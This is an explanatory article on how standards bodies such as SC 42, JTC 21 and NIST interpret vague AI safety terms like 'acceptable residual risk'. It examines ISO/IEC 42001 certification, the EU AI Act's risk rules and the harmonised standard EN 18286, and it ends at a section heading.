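# Technical standards bodies as interpreters of AI safety terms

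## Why AI safety terms need an interpreter, and which bodies offer one

Technical standards bodies publish common definitions, requirements and methods for an industry or a field of technology. Engineers have relied on their documents for more than a century, for products such as screw threads and medical devices. An international committee has been responsible for standards on artificial intelligence since 2017. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

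These documents matter to AI safety because lawmakers and AI developers write rules using vague terms such as "acceptable", "adequate" and "state of the art". Nobody can apply these terms to a particular AI system without further judgement. A standards body can make part of that judgement in advance and publish it. A term then has an authoritative meaning if developers, auditors and enforcers all have reason to treat the published reading as settled, because a law requires it or because practice has converged on it.

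Three bodies could interpret AI safety terms through the documents they write. SC 42 is a joint committee of two international standards organisations, JTC 21 is its European counterpart, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US government.

### What "acceptable" leaves open

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone mount a cyber attack. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company may still release it if it judges that the safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level", where residual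 risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The company says it will consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can already do, and how frequent and severe related events have been. It assigns no numbers or weights to these factors, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

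Suppose a new model gives attackers real help, its safeguards stop most of them, and a competitor already offers an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. Two people applying Google DeepMind's policy in good faith could disagree about whether the company may release the new model. One might find the harm attackers could still do with it too high, while the other might find that the release adds little to what attackers can already do. Google DeepMind leans towards the second view, writing that the marginal risk in such a case is likely low, but it lists the comparison with other models as one consideration among several.

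The same adjective appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which the company will not deploy a model whose residual risks exceed "acceptable risk levels". OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. These figures help identify which harms count, but they don't specify how probable such an incident may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

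The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same word in a binding rule. The rule applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some for assessing job applicants and borrowers. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's official text, requires providers to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible".

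Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the rule on how far a provider must reduce risk as "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from safety regulation. On this reading, a provider keeps reducing risk until a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the provider stop sooner, when the next safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs €2 million and prevents €1.5 million of expected harm. Under cost-benefit analysis, the provider could leave it out and call the remaining risk acceptable. On Teichmann's reading, the provider would probably have to install it before calling the remaining risk acceptable, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly.

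European regulators and a standards body have already disagreed over a phrase of this kind. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the dispute. EU law required manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". The drafters of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for these devices, treated this as roughly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows manufacturers to consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and ISO then clarified that the phrase ruled out economic considerations in Europe. The industry group for the firms that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document. The paper was criticising an early draft of the AI Act that contained the same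 phrase, which the final text no longer has. The episode is still a useful precedent because a standards body interpreted a vague legal term and a regulator rejected the interpretation.

Courts are unlikely to settle the meaning of the AI Act's terms soon. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Standards committees will probably interpret "acceptable" before any judge does.

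### Four things a document can supply

A document that interprets a phrase such as "acceptable residual risk" can supply a definition, a required process, a threshold or a test method. Many documents supply only one or two of these, and a reader who mistakes one for another will think a question is settled when it is still open.

A definition fixes what a word covers. Fraser and Bello y Villarino define residual risk as the risk that remains after risk controls, a meaning they take from a safety guide by ISO and IEC, the two international organisations behind SC 42. With that definition, the maker of the screening system and its auditor know they are discussing the same quantity, but not how much of it is acceptable. The Commission gave a less useful definition in a draft of its request for AI standards, where it defined "state of the art" as a "developed stage of technical capability at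 a given time". Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that this is close to circular, since it is unclear whether standards have to match the state of the art or determine it.

A required process is a series of steps that an organisation must carry out and usually document. For example, Article 9(2) of the Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, review data gathered after the system goes on the market, and adopt measures in response. An auditor can check whether the maker of the screening system did all this, but two makers could complete every step and accept very different error rates.

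A threshold is the line between passing and failing. For the screening system, the threshold might be wrongly rejecting no more than one qualified applicant in a hundred. The number is invented, but a rule of that form would let the auditor fail a system that didn't meet it.

A test method is a procedure for determining whether a system meets the threshold. It specifies whose applications to use, how many, who decides which applicants were qualified, and how to allow for chance. Without an agreed method, a maker could meet the threshold by choosing easy cases. The auditor also needs the threshold to decide whether a measured result passes.

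The AI Act goes only some way towards all four. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't set the thresholds or tests. Teichmann points out that the Act has no numeric limits for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to work out the metrics and acceptable levels over time.

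### The three bodies

Countries take part and vote in international and European standards work through national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States, BSI for Britain and DIN for Germany. Some are private associations and others are government offices. A company or university that wants to influence an international AI standard normally sends experts to its national body, which presents an agreed position to the committee. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was a call for such experts. According to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, the national committee ART/1 passes British views to both SC 42 and JTC 21.

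SC 42's full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It is part of JTC 1, a joint committee on information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental organisations based in Geneva. At a meeting in Vladivostok, JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42. The governing boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. Outside organisations with liaison status can contribute but not vote, and ISO's committee page lists the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Commission among them. SC 42 issues standards that set requirements, standards that only give guidance, and technical reports that survey a subject.

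One of its requirements documents, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard. This type of standard sets out which processes an organisation must run and document, such as assessing risks, assigning responsibility and reviewing results, but not how a product must perform. Of the four things above, it supplies definitions and a process. Two developers can therefore meet the standard even if one sells a much riskier product than the other.

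JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of European countries. They set it up in 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 adopts suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and writes its own to serve European needs and support EU law. It writes some of its documents in response to a standardisation request, a decision in which the European Commission asks for standards to support a law and specifies what they must cover. A standard that results from such a request is a harmonised standard. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the text, according to the Commission's questions and answers on AI standards.

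Both committees work by consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, not necessarily unanimity. A delegation that dislikes a clause but stops contesting it does not block the text. If several delegations keep objecting to something central, the drafters must revisit it.

NIST, by contrast, is a public agency with staff instead of members. The US Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is now part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff publish drafts of AI guidance, invite comments from anyone, and decide on the final text themselves, so no company or country has a vote. They produce frameworks, guidelines and technical reports, the best known of which is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. NIST has no power to regulate AI developers, and Teichmann cites its framework as an example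 of the American preference for voluntary guidance over binding duties.

### How a voluntary document gains force

None of the three bodies can compel a developer to do anything. Their documents gain force when someone else attaches consequences to them, which commonly happens in six ways.

- Citation in law: a legislature or regulator refers to the document in a legal text, as when EU authorities must presume that a provider who follows an officially cited harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers.
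- Statutory defence: a statute lets a developer answer a claim or an enforcement action by proving that it followed a named document.
- Procurement: a government department or a large company buys only from suppliers who follow the document.
- Contract: two parties write the document into their agreement, so that departing from it becomes a breach.
- Certification: an independent auditor checks an organisation against the document and issues a certificate that customers or insurers can ask to see.
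- Evidence of reasonable care: in a negligence case, a court compares what the developer did with what the document recommends, even if no law mentions it.

The routes differ considerably in strength. When the EU cites a standard, the burden of proof moves to the public authority, whereas a standard that serves only as evidence of care is one of the factors a judge weighs. Developers also use these documents more loosely. OpenAI writes that ISO 42001 and NIST's framework inform its approach to frontier risk, which doesn't commit the company to any particular clause of either. It is more definite about information security, where it aligns its programme with ISO 27001 and related standards and supports this with a recognised type of outside audit. The wording probably differs because security standards are much older than AI standards.

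The strongest route, harmonised standards, does not yet cover frontier models as such. According to the European Commission, the standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so does not give them the legal presumption of conformity.

### Why leave the task to standards bodies?

The usual argument for relying on standards bodies is their expertise. Few legislators could write a test method for a machine-learning system, but a standards committee can bring together people who build and test such systems. It can also borrow from older fields. ISO lists the committees for machinery safety, nuclear instrumentation and medical devices among those with access to SC 42's documents, and engineers in these fields have long had to decide how much residual risk to leave in a product. The argument is most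 convincing for definitions and test methods and weaker for thresholds, because measuring how often a system fails does not determine how often it should be allowed to fail. Fraser and Bello y Villarino hold that judgements of acceptable risk unavoidably depend on values, and they want regulators and the people affected to have a say in them.

Standards bodies let outsiders take part. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat, lists large and small businesses, researchers, consumer representatives and non-governmental organisations from more than 20 countries among the participants. Anyone interested can also comment on the drafts through public consultations run by national bodies. A company, by contrast, can revise its own safety framework without consulting outsiders.

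A common vocabulary would also let a developer that sells in Europe, America and Asia document its risks once, rather than translate them into new terms for each regulator. An auditor trained in one country could then understand the files of a company in another. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets European bodies adopt international standards in full, but this helps only where the international text fits the local law. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that providers need under the AI Act, and asked for a new European standard instead.

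## What the international standards say: SC 42's vocabulary and management system

SC 42 has published dozens of documents, on subjects from data quality to the environmental effects of AI. Five bear directly on terms such as "acceptable risk". ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, is the central one because it is the one an AI company can be certified against. The other four are a vocabulary, a guide to managing risk, a guide to assessing how a system affects people, and a set of rules for the firms that issue the certificates.

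### The documents around ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). This free, 60-page document defines terms about AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. ISO/IEC 42001 adopts these definitions and adds some of its own.

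ISO and IEC documents do not always use a word in the same sense, which makes a shared vocabulary less helpful. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a table of ISO and IEC definitions, includes two definitions of "bias". A report on trustworthy AI defines it as favouritism towards some things, people or groups, while a report on software testing defines it as the measured distance between a model's prediction and a fair one. An auditor can apply the second definition only after someone has decided which prediction would have been fair. "Control" also has two meanings. In SC 42's vocabulary it is a purposeful action on a process to meet an objective, while in ISO/IEC 42001 it is a measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as keeping logs or testing a model before release.

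ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. According to ISO (2024), it covers setting risk criteria, assessing and treating risks, and monitoring the results. It also relates these activities to the stages of an AI system's life and describes common sources of AI risk. A company can use the standard to find risks it has overlooked, but an auditor cannot fail a company for departing from it, because it is only guidance.

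The remaining two date from 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 must carry out this assessment. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifiers. Without such requirements, a company could look for a lenient auditor.

### Work on generative and frontier models

ISO published the vocabulary in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the vocabulary needs new terms for the systems that followed. SC 42 has drafted an amendment on generative AI, and national bodies voted on it between August and November 2025. The draft, ISO's *Information technology* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. It also defines large language models, prompts and tokens. ISO had not yet published the amendment by mid-2026.

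The draft describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. Safety alignment is the part of this effort that builds safeguards into a system and its use. These descriptions would help a developer and a regulator agree on which activity they are discussing, but not decide whether a given safeguard is good enough, because the draft does not state how well a safeguard has to work. None of its new definitions covers a frontier model or a dangerous capability.

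SC 42's other projects are somewhat more relevant to the problems of frontier developers. In mid-2026 ISO listed a committee draft of guidance on risks in generative AI systems. It also listed new projects on red teaming (testers attacking a system to find its weaknesses), the data an AI incident report should contain, and how to implement ISO/IEC 42001. No title in the list mentions frontier models.

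The red-teaming project could matter most for safety frameworks. A developer that promises adequate safeguards against misuse needs some way to measure how often attackers get past them. Developers currently choose their own methods, so an agreed method would make their results easier to compare. In mid-2026, however, the project was still at the stage before a committee draft.

### Two meanings of "risk"

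ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so a product that might sell better than planned carries a risk in this sense.

ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty". The definition doesn't mention objectives, but the standard's requirements do. An organisation has to identify the risks that "aid or prevent" achieving its AI objectives, which it sets itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the whole text without changes as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

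The AI Act instead defines risk, in Article 3(2), as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Under this definition, a benefit can't be a risk, and risk doesn't depend on the provider's objectives. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider harms to health, safety and fundamental rights.

A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of definition can matter. It sells software that screens job applications, and its objectives are to increase revenue and avoid legal costs. Each year the software screens 20,000 qualified applicants over fifty and wrongly rejects 3% of them, compared with 1% of younger qualified applicants. The difference of two percentage points means about 400 older applicants a year lose a fair chance of a job because of the software's bias.

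Few of these people will learn why they were rejected. The company's lawyers put the chance of losing a lawsuit over the bias at 2% a year and the cost of losing at €2 million, an expected loss of €40,000 a year. The company now writes a risk register, a list of risks with a rating for each.

| Event | Register based on the company's objectives | Register based on the AI Act's definition |
|---|---|---|
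| The software wrongly rejects older applicants more often | Low: an expected loss of €40,000 a year | High: almost certain to continue, and about 400 people a year lose a fair chance of a job |
| The largest customer moves to a competitor | High: the company loses a third of its revenue | Not listed: nobody's health, safety or rights suffer |
| The software proves more accurate than expected | Listed as an opportunity to enter new markets | Not listed: no harm |
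| A thief copies the applicants' files | High: fines and lost customers | High: a serious breach of privacy for thousands of people |

The definitions lead to different decisions in the first row. If retraining the model costs €500,000, a company that looks only at its own losses will probably leave the bias in place. A company using the Act's definition would put the bias near the top of its list and then have to reduce it as far as technically feasible.

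However, the left-hand register is cruder than ISO/IEC 42001 would allow. The standard requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The organisation must also carry out a separate impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse, and take the results into account when it assesses risk. The company should therefore record the consequences for the 400 applicants somewhere in its files.

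A note in ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation adopt a definition of risk from its own sector. It gives the example of the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards. That definition matches the one in the AI Act almost word for word. A company can therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 whether it uses the Act's concept of risk or another one.

The choice matters even more for frontier models, because most people a misused model could hurt are neither customers nor employees of the developer. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients bear most of the harm. A risk register based on the developer's objectives will give that harm its full weight only if preventing it is one of those objectives.

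### How ISO/IEC 42001 works, step by step

The standard requires an organisation to make several decisions but does not specify their order. The company that sells the screening software could make them as follows.

1. The company decides which activities and systems its management system covers. It includes the screening software and leaves out a chatbot that it offers to other customers.
2. It sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It decides to accept a difference of up to three percentage points in wrongful rejections between age groups.
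3. It assesses its risks and compares them with the criteria. The measured difference is two points, so the company classes the risk as acceptable.
4. It chooses controls for the risks it wants to reduce and compares its choice with a list of 38 controls in an annex to the standard, to check that it has missed nothing necessary. The list includes event logs, records of where data came from and a plan for telling users about incidents.
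5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. One control in the annex gives people a way to report a system's adverse effects. The company leaves it out, on the ground that its risk assessment did not find it necessary.
6. The responsible managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk.
7. Internal auditors check whether the company has met the standard's requirements and its own. Top management reviews the results, and the company corrects any failures. If it wants a certificate, an outside certifier carries out a further audit.

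An auditor could fault a careless company on many grounds, such as setting no criteria, ignoring the effects on applicants, or producing assessments that change each time somebody repeats them. An auditor could also question the decision in step 5, since applicants who cannot report a problem are unlikely to appear in the company's data. These checks have some value, because many organisations would probably discover risks simply by having to write them down and put a manager's name beside them.

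The auditor would find it much harder to object to the three percentage points. According to the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the criteria must support a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable risks, but the standard does not specify where to draw the line. Many of the 38 controls similarly ensure that a requirement exists but leave its content to the organisation. The control on testing requires an organisation to define its tests and specify criteria for using them, and the control on data quality requires it to set requirements for its data and meet them.

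Law can supply some of that content. An organisation's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so if a statute limited the difference between age groups to one percentage point, the company could not settle on three. But Article 9 of the AI Act contains no such limit, so a company that turns from the Act to ISO/IEC 42001 for the meaning of "acceptable" will still have to define it for itself.

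A frontier developer could use the capability levels in its safety framework as its risk criteria. An audit might then show whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved a release. Outsiders can rarely check either, so the audit would be useful evidence of whether the developer keeps its word. But the standard would give the auditor no basis for saying that a capability level was too high.

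### What a certificate proves about a model

Several large AI companies hold certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Schellman, an audit firm that the American accreditation body ANAB has approved for the work, issued it. CEPA, a policy institute, also names OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as holders.

The certificates cover different things. IBM's covers the management system behind its Granite language models. AWS has one for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from various developers. Microsoft has one for Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, some of which come from OpenAI. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft can therefore cite an audit of how Microsoft manages the model, but that audit is not evidence of how OpenAI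 trained it or decided that it was safe to release.

Schellman explains that a certified organisation must have a documented process for measuring AI risks and their potential consequences for itself, individuals and society, and must compare the results with its risk criteria. A certificate is good evidence that an outside auditor found such a process in use. It is also evidence that the company keeps records and has given named people responsibility for AI risk. Certifiers return to check that this remains true. AWS, for example, received its certificate in November 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings.

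The certificate does not report test results for any model. It does not show how often a model gives dangerous help to an attacker, how easily users can get around its safeguards, or how much risk the company decided to accept. CEPA similarly points out that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free of bias. A new model does not need a new certificate. The standard requires the company to repeat its risk assessment when it proposes a significant change, but the company does this itself, and the certifier may not see the records until the next audit.

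Company announcements tend to blur this distinction. Microsoft presents its certificate as demonstrating that its models "prioritize responsible innovation", although the auditors examined how Microsoft manages the models. Anthropic's announcement describes its certificate more carefully, as independent validation that the company has a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. But it also lists "rigorous testing" among the framework's key elements. Anthropic's tests may well be rigorous, but the standard contains no measure of rigour, so a reader would have to examine the tests themselves to establish that.

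Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence the certifier relied on. Under the standard, an organisation makes its list of controls available to interested parties "as appropriate" and can choose whether to publish the results of its impact assessment. Two companies with very different risk criteria can therefore display the same certificate, and customers can't tell how their criteria differ. If companies published their risk criteria and statements of applicability with the certificate, customers could at least compare the risks each company had agreed to accept.

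### Why the Commission rejected it for the AI Act

The European Commission explained its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how the Commission oversees the writing of AI standards. The Commission found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the overall objective between the standard and Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system.

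The objection about risk holds even though ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to use a definition that matches the Act's. Authorities must be able to presume that every provider following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirement, and they could not safely do so if the standard also let providers define risk in terms of their own objectives. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards includes a criterion on this point, that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

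The statement of applicability raises the same difficulty. JTC 21 is writing a European standard for Article 17 instead. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith explains that such a standard may not leave decisions to the provider's discretion, such as which controls to select from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. The invented company's decision to give applicants no way to report problems would be one such decision.

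The objection about purpose is more fundamental, because changing a definition would not remove it. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives and meeting its obligations, which include complying with the law and meeting the expectations of customers and other interested parties. Under Article 17, however, the management system exists to ensure compliance with the Act. Smith writes that "quality" in the European draft means this compliance, which surprises many people who know quality management from other fields.

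ISO/IEC 42001 has nevertheless become a European standard. CEN approved it without modification on 13 March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023), and national bodies had until September to adopt it. The "EN" now in front of its number means only that the European standards bodies have adopted the text, though a company could easily mistake it for approval under the AI Act. Adoption does not make the text a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

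### The case for a process standard

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can answer that an AI standard should focus on process because the technology changes quickly. The committee's documents partly support this. The 2022 vocabulary soon needed definitions of large language models and foundation models, and four years later the amendment containing them was still unpublished. The management system standard needed no such amendment, since a company can assess the risks of a new kind of model with the process it already uses. A numerical limit on, for example, how often a model may assist with a cyber attack could become useless as soon as attackers or models improved.

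The second argument concerns companies that work in many countries. India and the European standards bodies have adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, and NIST has published a table matching the parts of its own AI risk framework to clauses in the standard's final draft. A company that has made an inventory of its AI systems for one can use it for the other. ISO/IEC 42001 also shares its structure and core terms with ISO's standards on quality, information security and privacy, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its procedures to AI. CEPA calls the certificate AI's first "global trust mark" because customers anywhere can recognise it, at a time when governments have struggled to offer an alternative.

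Companies seem interested in the standard. BSI reported in 2026 that 26% of organisations were taking steps to align with it, but BSI sells certification and so has a reason to publicise demand.

Both arguments support having a process standard, but they are weaker reasons to do without anything more specific. Fixing a number for ten years is unwise in a fast-moving field, but a committee or regulator could set one for a year and then review it. Either could also require developers to publish and defend their own limits, which would work for any kind of model.

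Countries can agree on ISO/IEC 42001 partly because it doesn't require them to agree on how much risk is acceptable. A developer can use the same risk assessment in Delhi, Brussels and Washington, but the authorities in each place may still disagree about whether the public should bear the risk it describes.

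## How a European standard gains legal effect: EN 18286

The European standard EN 18286 has a special status under the AI Act that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, after the Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. In October 2026 EN 18286 became the first standard for the Act that the Commission cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

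### From the request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's training slides *From policy to practice* (2026), a harmonised standard can be cited in the Official Journal only if the Commission has issued a standardisation request.

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, in decision C(2023)3215, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Two years later it replaced that decision with C(2025)3871, which reflects the final Act. The new decision, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It gave CEN and CENELEC ten weeks, until 31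 August 2025, to finish the standards, although they had already reported significant delays.

JTC 21 had begun work on EN 18286 before the second request. Adam Leon Smith dates the project's approval to October 2024. The convenor of the working group responsible for it comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents smaller companies. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law to the experts and point out problems early.

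In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. According to the European Commission, the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The drafters could then correct these problems before the final assessment. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards in other fields, it often discovered such problems only after the committee had finished.

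The draft of EN 18286 was open for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, while national standards bodies collected comments and voted. Smith writes that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. JTC 21 then revised the text, which was approved in a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption by CEN and CENELEC to 12 July. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

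After a harmonised standard is published, it has legal effect under the Act only once the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission did this for EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert records as applicable from 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A citation can exclude part of a standard from this legal effect, so a provider needs to read the decision as well as the standard.

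The process took almost three and a half years from the first request, or two years from the approval of the project. The EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, so their providers have more than a year to set up a quality management system that follows the standard.

### What authorities must presume

If a provider's high-risk AI system conforms to a cited standard, or to part of one, Article 40 of the Act requires authorities to presume that the system meets the requirements which that standard or part covers. The European Commission explains in its Q&A page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity.

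The presumption applies only to standards the Commission has cited, so following a draft or a published standard that hasn't yet been cited does not trigger it. It covers only the requirements the standard addresses, so a provider that follows a standard on logging gets no presumption about its training data. It also concerns only compliance with the AI Act. If a rejected job applicant sues the maker of the screening software for age discrimination under another law, Article 40 does not require the court to presume that the maker complied with that law.

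Following the standard remains voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that it meets the Act. This could be expensive for a small company, which would have to explain and defend every choice that a competitor could justify by pointing to a clause in the standard. Many companies will therefore probably treat a cited standard as compulsory.

An authority can still challenge a provider that claims the presumption. Suppose the Commission cites a standard on accuracy, and the maker of the screening software declares that it has followed the standard. If the authority inspects the test records and finds that the maker left out a required test, the presumption no longer applies. If the maker carried out every test properly, the authority would need evidence that the software still breaches the Act, such as its own measurements showing many more errors among older applicants.

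If the standard itself may be at fault, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its citation. Such an objection affects every provider that relies on the standard, while a finding against one provider leaves the citation in place.

It is less clear how the presumption applies to EN 18286. For high-risk systems, Article 40 as adopted in 2024 refers to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section ends with Article 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2025 standardisation request likewise ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, though it also asks for a standard on Article 17. Smith wrote during the enquiry that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

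The Commission evidently believes that EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could do so and rejected that standard because of its content, not because it thought no standard could give a presumption for Article 17. Citing a standard would also have little purpose if it gave no presumption. But an authority could find support in the 2024 wording for contesting this view, and only the EU's courts could settle the question.

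### The annex that maps clauses to the Act

Each harmonised standard ends with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover; in EN 18286, this is Annex ZA. The annex shows authorities which duties a provider may claim to have met by following the standard, and shows providers which duties need other evidence.

Under the standardisation request, the structure of a standard must separate the clauses necessary for compliance from the others, and the annex must identify any relevant requirement that the standard omits or covers only in part. A standard that depends on a second standard may not be presented as covering the requirements that the second one addresses.

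If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must point out the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails. This prevents a committee from narrowing a legal duty by redefining a word. For example, the Act counts serious harm to a person's health as a serious incident. If a standard limited the term to permanent injuries, a provider that followed it would still have to report a serious injury from which the victim recovered.

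The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025 has clauses on many of the subjects in Article 17. The table pairs some of these clauses with the corresponding parts of the article.

| Duty in Article 17 | Clause in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| A strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4, Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| Staff and management responsibilities | 5.3, Roles, responsibility, and authorities |
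| Testing and validation procedures | 8.4, Verification and validation |
| Systems and procedures for managing data | 8.5, Data management |
| Monitoring a system after its release | 9.4, Post-market monitoring |
| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5, Reporting serious incidents |

The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability, which Article 17 does not list. The European Commission's *OJEU citation EC checklist* warns that a standard gives no presumption of conformity for requirements that are not in the relevant law, and must not imply otherwise. A provider would therefore need to consult Annex ZA before using such a clause as evidence of compliance.

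### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is for organisations of any size and sector that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. The requirements in the October 2025 draft cover the whole life of a product. Management adopts a quality policy and assigns responsibilities. The provider then plans how to address risks, controls the design of the system, tests it, manages its data and writes its documentation. After release, the provider has to manage suppliers and changes to the system, monitor the system, and handle serious incidents and any failures to meet requirements. It must also review and improve the quality management system.

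Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex to the draft shows which clauses of the two standards correspond. But under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own AI objectives, which may include higher revenue. In the European draft, a quality objective is a measurable goal for consistently meeting regulatory requirements throughout the system's life. The maker of the screening software could keep its revenue target, but that target would not count as a quality objective.

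The draft also elaborates on some of the terms that a risk assessment depends on. It defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, and notes that harm may be psychological, societal or economic. Under a note on "severity", the provider is to assess risks to fundamental rights by considering how many people the system affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the people at risk include children or others at disproportionate risk from the system.

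Under these definitions, the 400 older applicants who lose a fair chance of a job each year would clearly belong in the company's risk assessment. The company could not rate the harm as minor just because few of them are likely to sue. But the draft does not specify how severe the harm is. According to another note, the definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure, so two careful assessors could consider the same factors and still rate the harm differently.

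The draft is also more specific than the Act about the evidence a provider can collect. To verify its measures against risks to fundamental rights, a provider can consult people the system may affect, test the system in real conditions, or have independent experts from several fields review it. These are optional examples in a note. An annex gives further guidance on consulting the people affected.

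Smith explains that providers of most high-risk systems may assess their own quality management systems, so in most cases nobody outside the company will check all this before the product goes on sale. Independent assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies, have a role for certain biometric systems, such as face recognition. For the screening software, one of the company's own employees would therefore usually be the first to decide whether it has followed EN 18286, and an authority might look at the matter only after a complaint.

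### What the standard adds to "a strategy for regulatory compliance"

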